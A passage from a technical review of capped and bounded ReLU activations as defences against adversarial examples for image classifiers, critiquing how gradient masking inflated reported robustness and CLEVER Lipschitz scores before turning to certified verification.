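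The height of the ceiling can't explain this directly, because rescaling the weights would turn any of the networks with a ceiling of 1 into an equivalent network with a ceiling of 0.01. Training must therefore have produced weights that differ by more than scale. One plausible reason is that initial weights of ordinary size spread the units' inputs over a range much wider than 0.01. Almost every unit would then be off or saturated, so gradients would pass only through the few with inputs between 0 and 0.01.

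Several results fit this explanation. PGD should do at least as well as FGSM with the same budget, but the PGD-trained network with a ceiling of 0.01 classified 95.43% of the images correctly under PGD and only 89.21% under FGSM. Its true robust accuracy is therefore at most 89.21%, which cuts the ceiling's apparent gain over the uncapped network from 8.7 points to 2.5. PGD's settings were also weak. Its ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.1, the whole budget, so a pixel that starts at its original value reaches the edge of the budget only if every step moves it in the same direction.

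The Carlini-Wagner attack had no limit on the size of its perturbations, so it should have fooled every network on every image, but about 8% of the images survived when the activation ceiling was 0.01. Sooksatra and colleagues interpret this as a trend towards robustness, but the attack's search more likely got stuck.

They also ran PGD until the gradient became zero, and counted a shorter distance to that point as greater robustness, because a gradient-based attack can't continue from there. This measure rewards gradient masking, so the small network with one saturated unit described earlier would get a perfect score even though a change of 0.043 fools it.

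Sooksatra and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack or an attack aimed at the ceiling. They acknowledged that their method works only on small datasets such as MNIST, because low ceilings leave too little gradient to train larger networks.

### Ceilings that shrink during training

The same group's answer to this training problem, in 2024, was the dynamic-max-value ReLU, or D-ReLU. Each unit i has its own ceiling mᵢ:

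f(x) = min(max(x, 0), mᵢ)

The ceilings start at 100, so early training resembles training with ordinary ReLUs. A penalty in the loss then lowers them while the weights adapt. The ceilings are learned from the training data and are the same for every input after training.

The experiments covered MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes), on architectures from small dense networks to ResNet-101. Each network had one extra dense layer before its output, which used D-ReLUs in the new design and ordinary ReLUs in the others. The ℓ∞ perturbation limit was 0.1 on MNIST and 0.01 on CIFAR-10, about a third of the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

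Varying the weight of the penalty comes closest to isolating the effect of the ceiling. With no penalty, the MNIST networks had no robustness. A larger penalty raised accuracy under FGSM, PGD and two versions of Auto-PGD, while clean accuracy stayed roughly constant until the penalty became too large. None of these D-ReLU networks were trained on adversarial examples, but on CIFAR-10 their average rank across architectures and attacks was better than that of networks with adversarial training, including TRADES. On TinyImageNet, D-ReLU did worse on most architectures.

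The proposers used significance tests to support the CIFAR-10 ranking. Such tests can show that a ranking is consistent across attacks, but not that the attacks were strong. The adversarially trained models used for comparison also received only ten epochs of adversarial training, after ordinary training.

D-ReLU was tested with better attacks than the static version, including Auto-PGD with the DLR loss and Square Attack, both close relatives of AutoAttack's components. However, its proposers reported each attack separately instead of taking the worst case for each image. Against Square, D-ReLU did best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three of the larger architectures. This is the best evidence for the design, because Square doesn't depend on gradients.

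But the position of the capped layer weakens even this evidence. The layer sits just before the output, and all information passes through it. If small changes to an image leave every unit in it saturated or off, the logits stay constant and Square has nothing to guide its search either, even though a larger change within the budget might still flip the class. When the proposers moved the capped layer to just after the input, robustness was lower under all the white-box attacks. Masking would produce this pattern, since a ceiling near the output can block the whole gradient, but so would a real benefit from capping late.

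The Carlini-Wagner results give another reason for doubt. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attack had an ℓ2 limit of 18, which is enormous for pixel values between 0 and 1. If the colour values of a CIFAR-10 image typically differ from mid-grey by 0.3, replacing the whole image with grey takes a change of 0.3 × √3072, or about 17. Accuracy well above chance at such a limit means that the attack failed. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under this attack rose with the penalty. If the limit there was also 18, lower ceilings were making the attack fail more often, and the accuracy does not measure how close the nearest adversarial example was.

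Only one layer of a D-ReLU network is capped, so an adaptive attack would have been easy to build, for example by transferring adversarial examples from an uncapped copy. The reported experiments include no adaptive attack and no network that combines D-ReLU with adversarial training.

### A tent instead of a plateau

Rozsa and Boult (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness by Reducing Open Space Risk via Tent Activations*, argued that a ceiling isn't enough. Their activation rises to a peak and falls back to zero:

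f(x) = max(0, δ − |x|)

With δ = 1, an input of 0 gives 1, an input of 0.5 or −0.5 gives 0.5, and an input of 3 gives 0. A bounded ReLU with t = 1 returns 1 for an input of 3.

They regarded each unit as a weak classifier that should respond only to inputs resembling its training data. They called a response far from that data open space risk, and measured it by the area under the activation's curve there. This area is finite for a tent but infinite for a ReLU, and also for a sigmoid or a bounded ReLU, because their plateaus never end.

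A tent activation is flat only where the unit is off. A bounded ReLU is also flat above its ceiling, so small disturbances don't change its output when its input is far above that point. At a tent's peak, a small change to the input in either direction lowers the output.

Rozsa and Boult learned one δ per layer, starting at 1 and kept between 0.05 and 1. A penalty on δ made the tents narrower. They compared tent networks with ordinary and adversarially trained ReLU networks, using six white-box attacks from the IBM library. FGSM, PGD, the closely related basic iterative method (BIM) and an ℓ∞ version of Carlini-Wagner could perturb inputs by at most 0.3 on MNIST and 0.032 on CIFAR-10. DeepFool and the ℓ2 Carlini-Wagner attack had no limit on perturbation size. PGD, BIM and DeepFool ran for up to 100 steps.

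The table shows Rozsa and Boult's main results, except those for BIM, which almost match those for PGD. The last column gives accuracy on FGSM images made using the ordinary ReLU network. The tent networks are those they chose for their headline averages.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | C-W ℓ2 | C-W ℓ∞ | FGSM, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU | 99.50% | 11.82% | 0.39% | 7.49% | 5.82% | 40.00% | |
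| MNIST, ReLU, adversarial training | 99.36% | 96.13% | 91.46% | 2.09% | 85.17% | 94.58% | 97.86% |
| MNIST, tent | 99.20% | 87.56% | 88.37% | 92.92% | 95.81% | 97.77% | 73.90% |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 95.58% | 42.37% | 2.98% | 25.52% | 3.58% | 4.11% | |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU, adversarial training | 86.72% | 64.95% | 51.56% | 9.78% | 17.91% | 54.91% | 85.03% |
| CIFAR-10, tent | 85.27% | 83.62% | 84.63% | 83.41% | 23.65% | 81.23% | 82.48% |

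Across the six attacks on MNIST, the tent network's accuracy averaged 91.8% and the adversarially trained network's averaged 76.8%. DeepFool accounts for the whole difference. Without it, the averages are 91.6% for the tent network and 91.8% for the adversarially trained one. Its perturbations have no size limit, so the adversarially trained network's 2.09% accuracy under DeepFool shows only that the attack worked, while the tent network's 92.92% shows that it nearly always failed.

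On MNIST, the transferred images cut the tent network's accuracy to 73.90%, lower than any of the white-box attacks did. An attacker with full access could use the same images, so 73.90% is an upper limit on the tent network's robust accuracy at that budget. The adversarially trained network's lowest accuracy within the budget is 91.46%. Rozsa and Boult's published results suggest that adversarial training is the better defence on MNIST.

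The CIFAR-10 tent network shows the same signs of masking. PGD lowered its accuracy by only 0.6 points from the clean figure, less than FGSM did. The transferred FGSM images lowered it more than either.

Comparing tents with ReLUs tests the whole shape and the width penalty together. Isolating the effect of the tent's fall back to zero would require a comparison with a bounded ReLU that has a learned ceiling and a similar penalty. Rozsa and Boult did train an MNIST network with tents but no width penalty. Its activations could not exceed 1, but it classified only 2.39% of the images correctly under PGD. Bounding the outputs therefore did almost nothing by itself, and the apparent gain came from making the tents narrow. That gain was also fragile, as accuracy under PGD was 75.20% with a penalty weight of 0.10, 88.37% with 0.12 and 67.59% with 0.14.

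The tests of tents didn't combine them with adversarial training or include an attack designed for them, and AutoAttack didn't exist yet. As with the static capped ReLU and D-ReLU, the proposers ran these tests themselves.

### The bend near zero

Adversarial training uses gradients both to make the adversarial examples and to update the weights. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) suspected that the ReLU harms both steps because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet using one-step PGD with an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 4/255, and tested them using 200-step PGD with the same perturbation size.

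For their first experiment they kept the ReLU for computing outputs and replaced only its slope when computing gradients. The substitute was the slope of the parametric softplus, a ReLU with a rounded corner:

f(x) = (1/α) ln(1 + e^(αx))

A larger α gives a sharper bend, and they used α = 10.

| Smooth slope used for | Clean | PGD, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Making adversarial examples | 68.3% | 34.5% |
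| Updating weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

All four networks are ordinary ReLU networks after training, so the 3.9-point gain comes from training alone. Using the softplus for the outputs as well raised robust accuracy to 38.7%. The best activation tested was SiLU, which multiplies x by the sigmoid of x. It reached 42.3% robust accuracy and 69.7% accuracy on clean images.

These functions also differ from the ReLU in giving nonzero outputs for negative inputs. To rule this out as the cause of the robustness gains, Xie and colleagues designed a smooth function that is exactly zero for negative inputs, and it still reached 40.3% robust accuracy. They also added a kink to a smooth activation, the exponential linear unit (ELU), which is smooth at zero when its parameter is 1. Raising the parameter to 2 makes the slope jump from 2 to 1 at zero, and robust accuracy fell from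 41.1% to 33.2%. A version of the ELU that stays smooth at every parameter value lost at most 0.5 points.

The effect was less consistent on CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack, softplus beat the ReLU by 2.3 points on a ResNet-18, but SiLU and ELU did worse than the ReLU.

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, made the shape itself learnable, with one or two parameters for the whole network. They used PGD adversarial training and ran AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ size of 0.031. On a large CIFAR-10 network trained with six million extra synthetic images, the ReLU reached 59.27%. The fixed softplus with α = 1 reached only 49.14%, but the version with a learned α reached 60.94%. Their own design, a modified SiLU, reached 61.96%. (The CIFAR-10 tent network's 84.63% under PGD, without any adversarial training or extra data, would be far above all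 of these if it were real.)

Smoothness alone doesn't help, and a bend that is too gentle can do a lot of harm. Dai and colleagues found that training moved the learned softplus and SiLU towards the shape of the ReLU, and concluded that high but finite curvature near zero is best. The gains also depended on the extra data. Without it, the learned softplus scored 44.48% on a ResNet-18, about the same as the ReLU's 44.58%.

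### What this suggests for a second kink

A bounded ReLU has the ReLU's kink at zero and another at t, where the slope drops from 1 to 0. If Xie and colleagues are right about why kinks do harm, the second kink should make adversarial training less effective. The slope changes by as much at t as it does at the kink in their ELU with parameter 2. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) offers some theoretical support. In its analysis of ReLU networks, the gradient can change by a fixed amount near a kink, however small the change in the weights, and the paper concludes that the loss in adversarial training becomes more rugged. This reasoning concerns upper limits, so it doesn't show how much harm a particular kink does.

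The location of the kink should matter too, because many units have inputs near zero but few may have inputs near a ceiling of 6. Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained ReLU6 network showed no sign of serious harm, although their attacks were too short to rule it out.

Neither Xie and colleagues nor Dai and colleagues included a hard ceiling in their main comparisons. One function that Dai and colleagues tried comes close. It is zero for negative inputs, and for positive inputs it is

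f(x) = x + α(√(x² + 1) − 1)

With α = 0, this function is the ReLU. With α = −1, it levels off at 1, giving about 0.59 for an input of 1, 0.84 for 3 and 0.95 for 10, so the family includes a softly capped ReLU. When α was learned during adversarial training, the function beat the ReLU by 0.07 to 0.95 points in four CIFAR-10 settings. In ordinary training, varying α had no clear, consistent effect on robustness to weak attacks, and Dai and colleagues inferred that behaviour on positive inputs matters less than behaviour near or below zero.

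This is mild evidence against a large benefit from ceilings, because training could have bent the function towards a ceiling. But the whole network shared a single α, and the small gains don't show whether training moved α towards −1.

A direct test would train four networks in the same way, one each with a ReLU, a smooth ReLU, a bounded ReLU and a smooth bounded ReLU. The smooth bounded ReLU can be written as softplus(x) − softplus(x − t), where t is the ceiling. Comparing the four networks under AutoAttack and an attack aimed at the ceiling would separate the effect of the bound from that of the kink at the bound.

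### A clipped softplus under AutoAttack

A more recent design combines a smooth bend with a ceiling. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RCR-AF*, proposed the function

f(x) = x + (1/α) ln(1 + e^(−αx))

and first clipped x to the range from −γ/α to γ/α. Without the clipping, this is algebraically the same as the parametric softplus. The clipping adds a ceiling at about γ/α. They fixed γ at about 66.7, so α = 36 puts the ceiling at 1.85.

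Their theoretical argument uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of networks can fit random labels. A lower value gives a better guarantee that performance on training data carries over to new data. One part of the argument is that clipping keeps the activation's largest slope below 1, but for γ = 66.7 the slope is only about 10⁻²⁹ below 1. The other part is that the outputs have a limited range, which bounds how much they can change but not how quickly they change with the input.

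The clipped softplus was tested in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 400 epochs of PGD adversarial training. At its best setting, α = 36, it reached 51.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 49.82% for the ReLU and 49.36% for GELU, another smooth activation. The paper gives neither the perturbation budget nor the clean accuracy of these networks. With ordinary training, the best setting reached 96.50% on clean images and the ReLU reached 95.98%.

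AutoAttack makes this a much stronger test than those of the static capped ReLU or the tent, although Yu and colleagues report no attack designed to target the clipping. They compare the activations less carefully. Each ReLU and GELU figure is the best of three runs, while each setting of α had only one. The extra runs favour the older activations, but choosing the best α from a range of 5 to 50 after seeing the results favours the new one.

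Yu and colleagues didn't train an unclipped version, so the gain of 2.1 points can't be attributed to the ceiling. Xie and colleagues had found a gain of 2.3 points over the ReLU with a plain softplus, which has no ceiling, also using a ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and AutoAttack. The training differed, but a gain of this size doesn't require a ceiling.

Raising α from 5 to 50 lowers the ceiling from about 13.3 to 1.3, but it also makes the bend at zero ten times sharper, and Dai and colleagues had found that this sharpness matters. Varying α therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the ceiling either. Holding α at 36 and changing only γ would move the ceiling without changing the bend, but Yu and colleagues left experiments with γ to future work.

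## Estimated Lipschitz scores

A capped activation can make an attack fail without making the network more robust. Weng and colleagues designed CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) to measure robustness without relying on attacks. The score estimates the guaranteed radius, which is the margin divided by its local Lipschitz constant. They tried it on several networks, two of them with bounded ReLUs, and concluded that the cap had made the MNIST network more robust. But their own attack results show that many of that network's scores are too high.

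### From sampled gradients to a score

Zantedeschi and colleagues measured the loss gradient only at the images. CLEVER samples the margin's gradient throughout a ball around each image. It then estimates the largest gradient norm in the ball using extreme value theory, which describes how the largest of many random values is distributed.

For one image x₀ and one rival class, the algorithm works as follows:

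1. Let g be the margin over that rival.
2. Draw 1,024 random points, spread uniformly over a ball of radius R = 5 around x₀.
3. Compute the gradient of g at each point and keep only the largest norm in the batch.
4. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
5. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its upper end point, â, as the estimate of the Lipschitz constant.
6. Report g(x₀) / â, or R if that is smaller.

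The untargeted score is the smallest result over all rival classes. With 500 batches, each class requires 512,000 gradients per image. On the graphics card that Weng and colleagues used, a batch took 8.9 seconds for Inception-v3, so all 500 would take about 74 minutes. They found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough for their ImageNet networks.

The choice of distribution rests on a theorem about maxima. If the largest value in ever larger batches settles into a stable distribution after rescaling, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull because it has a finite upper end, as the gradient norms of a Lipschitz function do. The probability that a batch maximum is at most y is

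G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)ᶜ)

for y below a, and 1 from there on. Here a is the end point, b sets the spread and c the shape.

This works well when large gradients thin out smoothly towards the maximum. For example, if the norms were spread evenly between 0 and 10, the maximum of 1,024 samples would average 9.99, and the fit would put the end point very close to 10. With a margin of 5, the score would be 0.5.

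ReLU and bounded ReLU networks are less convenient, because their gradient is constant within each linear piece. Weng and colleagues proved that the gradient norm of a ReLU network with one hidden layer takes only finitely many values, each with a probability equal to its share of the ball's volume. If the steepest piece fills a hundred-millionth of the ball, the samples will almost certainly miss it, and the maxima from other pieces may not indicate how steep it is.

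Weng and colleagues tested how well the distribution fitted the sampled maxima. For every network except the bounded one on MNIST, the fit passed on at least 98% of images. The bounded MNIST network had the lowest pass rate for every combination of norm and target class, between 93.3% and 98.2%. Even a good fit can't rule out a steeper piece that no sample reached.

### Scores and attacks on the same networks

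Weng and colleagues compared a seven-layer CNN with ordinary ReLUs to one with bounded ReLUs on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives their untargeted results, averaged over test images. Both attacks succeeded on every image.

| Network | Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2 | CLEVER, ℓ2 | Iterative FGSM, ℓ∞ | CLEVER, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU | 1.500 | 0.721 | 0.288 | 0.057 |
| MNIST, bounded | 1.337 | 0.833 | 0.285 | 0.065 |
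| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 0.195 | 0.072 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-10, bounded | 0.159 | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.001 |

On CIFAR-10, the ceiling lowered both the scores and the attack distortions, and Weng and colleagues called it an ineffective defence there. On MNIST, the ℓ2 score rose by 16% while the distortion found by the Carlini-Wagner attack fell by 11%. They took the higher score as a sign of greater resilience and didn't discuss the lower distortion.

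Those two changes don't strictly contradict each other, since the attack gives only an upper limit on the minimum distortion. But even if the scores were valid lower limits, they wouldn't show that the ceiling helped. The average minimum distortion would lie between 0.721 and 1.500 for the ordinary network and between 0.833 and 1.337 for the bounded one, so either network could be more robust.

### Lower limits that exceed successful attacks

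The targeted results are stronger evidence against the score. The next table shows the average ℓ2 figures for the two MNIST networks. The runner-up is the class with the second-highest probability, which is usually the easiest target.

| Target class | ReLU, Carlini-Wagner | ReLU, CLEVER | Bounded, Carlini-Wagner | Bounded, CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely | 2.377 | 1.257 | 2.349 | 3.312 |
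| Random | 2.005 | 1.227 | 1.923 | 2.565 |
| Runner-up | 1.504 | 0.987 | 1.404 | 1.583 |

The ceiling on activations raised the average score by 60% to 163%, yet the attack needed slightly smaller changes to succeed for all three kinds of target. In all three cases, the average score that Weng and colleagues computed for the bounded network exceeds the average distortion of successful attacks on the same images, so the scores can't all be true lower limits on the distortion an attack needs.

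A few extreme images can't account for the gap. No score can exceed 5, so an image's score can be at most 5 above its attack distortion. For the least likely target, the averages differ by 0.963, so the score must be too high on at least 0.963/5, or 19%, of the images. The same calculation gives at least 12% for random targets. The real shares are probably much larger.

The ℓ∞ averages also look suspicious, although they don't cross. For the least likely target, the bounded network's score was 0.257 and iterative FGSM succeeded at 0.276, so the estimated lower limit would be 93% of the upper one. On the ordinary network, the figures were 0.090 and 0.313, or 29%. It seems more likely that the bounded network's score is again too high than that the estimate became so much tighter.

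Such errors also occur with softplus units, which have no ceiling. Weng and colleagues tested networks with one hidden layer of these units. For the runner-up target, the average ℓ2 score exceeded the Carlini-Wagner distortion on both MNIST (1.383 against 1.128) and CIFAR-10 (0.599 against 0.262). The scores hardly varied with the target, although the runner-up has the smallest margin by definition, so the cause may be a mistake in selecting the class rather than in the sampling. In their image-by-image comparison on ImageNet, the ℓ2 score exceeded the Carlini-Wagner distortion on 15% to 25% of images for Inception-v3, though usually by little, and on at most 4% for ResNet-50 and MobileNet.

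The bounded MNIST network's untargeted score may look acceptable only because it is the lowest of nine estimates. If the errors differ between classes, taking the lowest discards the worst overestimates. This would explain why the untargeted score (0.833) is about half the runner-up score (1.583), although the attack distortions are almost equal (1.337 and 1.404). The two scores are also averaged over different numbers of images, 100 and 500.

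### The attack results and the 2017 test

Even if the Lipschitz scores are unreliable, the attacks provide a second independent test of the ceiling. With random targets, the bounded network's average ℓ2 distortion was 4% lower than the ordinary network's on MNIST and 19% lower on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner had found it 5% higher on MNIST and 4% higher on CIFAR-10. The two MNIST differences are small and in opposite directions, as one would expect if the ceiling did very little and training runs varied by a few percent. The CIFAR-10 drop is larger, but the undefended CIFAR-10 networks in the two papers differ by even more.

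For the least likely target on CIFAR-10, the distortion fell by about half, from 0.836 to 0.407. This result deserves less weight because the Carlini-Wagner attack may not have come close to the minimum distortion on the undefended network. It failed to do so on another network in the same comparison, where its average ℓ2 distortion was 2.065, while iterative FGSM achieved 1.540 without trying to minimise ℓ2.

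This comparison assumes that the bounded networks were trained without Gaussian noise. That is most likely true, but the published descriptions don't confirm it. Weng and colleagues describe the defence only as replacing the ReLU with a bounded ReLU. Their code repository, *CLEVER* by huanzhang12, lists the model as a seven-layer CNN with bounded ReLU and doesn't mention noise either. The attack results also suggest that no noise was used, because distortions fell here, whereas noise had clearly raised them in Carlini and Wagner's test.

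### How random samples could miss a steep region

One possible explanation for the inflated scores is that saturated units make the network flat at almost all sampled points but steep where an attack goes. The geometry of the sampling makes this plausible, but Weng and colleagues didn't test it.

In 784 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. For a ball of radius 5 around an image, there is a 93% chance that all 512,000 sampled points are more than 4.9 from the image. The successful attacks on the bounded MNIST network had average lengths between 1.3 and 2.4. The samples are much further away, but their directions are random, so they typically move the image only 0.18 along any given direction. An attack of length 1 can move it by the full 1 in a direction chosen to change the network's output.

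Take an image with 784 pixels, and let s and r be the distances that a change moves it along two perpendicular directions. One hidden unit with a ceiling of 1 responds to s, and the margin is g:

h = clip(20s + 21, 0, 1)
g = 2h − 1 + 0.2r

At the original image, s and r are zero, the unit is saturated and g is 1. Moving s to −1.025 lowers h to 0.5 and brings g to zero, so the minimum ℓ2 distortion is about 1.025. But the unit stays saturated until s falls below −1, and the probability of that at a random point from the ball is below 1 in 100 million. The chance that it happens in any of the 512,000 samples is about 0.4%. If it happens in none of them, every sampled gradient has a length of 0.2, and the score is 1/0.2 = 5, almost five times the true minimum.

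Without the ceiling, the unit outputs 21, the margin is 41 and the gradient has length 40. The score is 41/40 = 1.025, which is correct. Adding the ceiling raises the score to 5 without moving the decision boundary.

Two of Weng and colleagues' observations fit this explanation. They tried an older estimator, which uses the slopes between pairs of random points instead of gradients. For the least likely target on MNIST, it gave an average ℓ2 score of 9.9 for the ordinary network and 52.1 for the bounded one, before they limited the results to 5. Both figures are useless as lower limits, but the increase suggests that the bounded network is flat, relative to its margin, between typical random points. They also found that the number of batches hardly affected the score except for the bounded MNIST network, for which they recommended more samples.

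A direct test would compare the sampled gradients with those on the straight line from each image to its adversarial example. If the margin falls to zero over a distance of 2.35, its slope must reach at least margin/2.35 somewhere on that line. An image with that distortion and a score of 3.31 would therefore have a true Lipschitz constant at least 41% above the estimate. Adding points from successful attacks to the random sample would reveal errors of this size with little extra computation.

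### Comparisons with exact constants

Researchers can compute the local Lipschitz constant of a small network exactly and use it to check the estimator without running an attack. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) wrote the problem as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation in which some variables, here the ones recording which ReLUs are on, must be whole numbers. Their method can take exponential time. They also proved that, under a standard complexity-theory assumption, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a good approximation for every ReLU network.

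The experiment used networks with three hidden layers of 20 units, trained to distinguish the digits 1 and 7, and ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.1. CLEVER's estimate of the Lipschitz constant was 37% too low on average, which would make the resulting robustness radius about 59% too large. The largest gradient norm among randomly selected points was 42% too low, so CLEVER's use of extreme value theory corrected only a small part of the shortfall.

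CLEVER can also overestimate the Lipschitz constant. On networks with ten inputs, trained on artificial data, its estimate was 28% too high, while the largest sampled gradient norm was 33% too low. An overestimate is the safer error because it makes the radius too small, but a user who doesn't know the exact constant can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) describes another check on CLEVER's estimates, using interval arithmetic that accounts for rounding. In a tiny ReLU network with two inputs, CLEVER's estimate was 13% too low for a very small box around the point where the kinks of two units cross, but close to the correct value for a larger box. In a small MNIST network, the estimate was almost exact for a region of radius 0.001. A region that small may cross few kinks, or none, which leaves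 few different gradients for the samples to miss.

These experiments show that sampling can miss steep regions even with ordinary ReLUs, which have no ceiling. They don't measure how much a ceiling adds to the error.

### Goodfellow's objection

Goodfellow argued that gradient masking misleads CLEVER in the same way as it misleads attacks. His main example puts a staircase in front of an ordinary classifier:

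h(x) = ceil(cx) / c

The function rounds each pixel value up to the next of c levels. With c = 255, it reduces the image to eight-bit precision, which hardly affects the classifier. But the function is flat except at its jumps, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER gives the highest possible score, even though the adversarial examples still exist.

CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, and a function with jumps doesn't have one. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp. As the ramps get narrower, the chance that a sample lands on one approaches zero.

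This argument is valid in the limit, but the ramps would have to be extremely narrow. In Goodfellow's illustration, the ramps are a fifth as wide as the steps. At a random point near an MNIST image, about 157 of the 784 pixels would then be on ramps with a slope of 5, and the gradient would typically be about √5, or 2.2, times as long as without the staircase, so the score would fall instead of rising. For all 512,000 samples to miss every ramp, the ramps would have to fill well under 1 part in 400 million of each step, which is finer than single-precision numbers can resolve for most pixel values.

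Sampling can miss the slope of a saturated hidden unit even in less extreme cases. In the example with the score of 5, the ramp is 0.05 wide, and the samples almost never move far enough in its direction to reach it.

Goodfellow also pointed out that computers round all numbers, so even a mathematically smooth function changes in small jumps when computed. CLEVER has no check for when this makes its estimate wrong, so a user who gets a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

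### The reply, and saturated hidden units

Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that CLEVER is a white-box tool for network designers. It computes gradients by backpropagation, not from small differences between outputs, so in their view the rounding of outputs doesn't matter. In the repository, huanzhang12 calls Goodfellow's comments "inappropriate and not applicable".

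Backpropagation avoids the rounding problem in many cases, but it doesn't help with a bounded ReLU, because the error there comes from points that weren't sampled. The slope above the ceiling is zero, so the computer returns the correct derivative at each sampled point.

They also noted that CLEVER avoids a saturated softmax by using logits. Using logits doesn't restore the slope of a saturated hidden unit, either in CLEVER or in an attack.

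They argue that many random points are likely to escape a region of masked gradients. This is reasonable if the flat region is small and surrounds only the original image, but it fails if the network is also flat at nearly all random points. In the example above, half a million samples have a 0.4% chance of finding the slope.

Weng and colleagues handled staircases and similar input transformations with BPDA, which substitutes a usable slope when computing the gradient. Since the transformed image is close to the original, they treated the transformation's slope as 1. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with 100 images, using JPEG compression and a reduction of each colour value from eight bits to three. The average ℓ2 scores fell by 19% to 28% and stayed below the Carlini-Wagner distortions for the original network. This is a good answer to the staircase example, because the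 transformations no longer inflated the score.

BPDA is harder to justify for a ceiling than for three-bit colours. Three-bit colours still resemble the original ones, but a unit with an input of 21 and a ceiling of 1 outputs 1. Giving that unit a slope of 1 combines the gradient of an uncapped network with the margin of a capped one. In the example, this produces a score of 1/40, or 0.025. That is a valid lower limit because 40 is the true maximum slope within the ball, but it is far below the minimum distortion of 1.025. In deeper networks, the substituted slopes might cancel each other, so the score wouldn't always be a valid limit.

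The reply therefore deals with saturated outputs and transformations that barely change the image, but not with saturated hidden units. Its experiments didn't include a bounded ReLU network. Neither Goodfellow nor the reply discussed the targeted MNIST results, which support his conclusion better than the staircase does because they come from a trained network and the estimated lower limits exceed changes that fooled it.

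### A score that includes curvature

The same paper introduced a second-order score for networks whose activations have no corners. The original score assumes that the margin could fall at its steepest rate all the way to the boundary. The new one starts from the slope at the image and limits how quickly that slope can change. With γ for the margin at the image, b for the gradient norm there and A for the largest curvature in the ball,

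g(x₀ + δ) ≥ γ − b‖δ‖ − ½A‖δ‖²

The right-hand side reaches zero at

‖δ‖ = (−b + √(b² + 2Aγ)) / A

which is the guaranteed radius, as long as it doesn't exceed R. For example, γ = 1, b = 2 and A = 4 give a radius of 0.37. The curvature A is the largest norm of the matrix of second derivatives, and Weng and colleagues estimated it by sampling and extrapolating, as they had done for the gradient.

On a CIFAR-10 network with tanh units, the second-order score was larger than the other score on 82% of the images for the runner-up target, although the averages were close at 0.026 and 0.024. For the least likely target, the second-order score had the lower average, at 0.051 against 0.057. All the averages were well below the Carlini-Wagner distortions, which were 0.101 for the runner-up and 0.310 for the least likely class. Tanh is also bounded, so using a bounded activation doesn't always push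 the average score above the attack distortion.

The second-order score can't be used on a bounded ReLU network. The network's second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the corners, where they don't exist, so sampling would give A = 0. The formula then reduces to γ/b, which is DeepFool's quotient and gives no guarantee. Rounding the corners would let the formula apply, but the curvature would be concentrated in narrow bends that random samples could miss.

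The 2026 review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* still describes CLEVER as a standard example of Lipschitz estimation. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) lists it among attempts to compute tighter upper bounds on the local Lipschitz constant, but CLEVER's estimate comes from samples and can fall below the true value. A robustness guarantee needs an upper bound that is proven to hold, and Huang and colleagues use learned ceilings in a bound of this kind.

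## Certified robustness with learned ceilings

A proof of robustness must cover every input within the perturbation budget, including those that no attack or random sample reaches. A verifier, a program that searches for such proofs, typically starts from the permitted pixel values and works forwards through the network, calculating what values each unit can receive and output. A ceiling makes some of these calculations easier and others harder.

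### How a verifier handles a ceiling

The simplest method, interval propagation, computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each unit's input. A bounded ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so its output lies between f(l) and f(u). With a ceiling of 1, inputs between 0.4 and 3.0 give outputs between 0.4 and 1, a range of width 0.6. An ordinary ReLU would pass on the full width of 2.6. To find the width of the input range for a unit in the next layer, the verifier multiplies each output width by the absolute value of the corresponding weight and adds the results, so a narrower range in one layer also narrows the ranges after it.

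This advantage is partly illusory, because a ceiling also reduces the differences between classes, and training can use larger weights to restore both those differences and the width of the range. The ceiling is more useful when l is already above it. The unit then outputs exactly t for every permitted input, so its output range has zero width and it passes on none of the disturbance.

Intervals are often too pessimistic because they ignore that units depend on the same pixels. If two units both output x, with x between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic allows anything from −1 to 1. A linear relaxation avoids some of this loss by enclosing the graph of each activation between straight lines, which preserves part of the link between a unit's input and its output. When the interval crosses both kinks of a bounded ReLU, so that l is below 0 and u is above t, the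 tightest enclosure has two lines above the graph and two below it:

upper lines: t(x − l)/(t − l) and t

lower lines: 0 and tx/u

For l = −1, u = 3 and t = 1, the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and 1, and the lower lines are 0 and x/3. For an input of 0.5, the true output is 0.5, but the verifier has to allow any output between 0.17 and 0.75.

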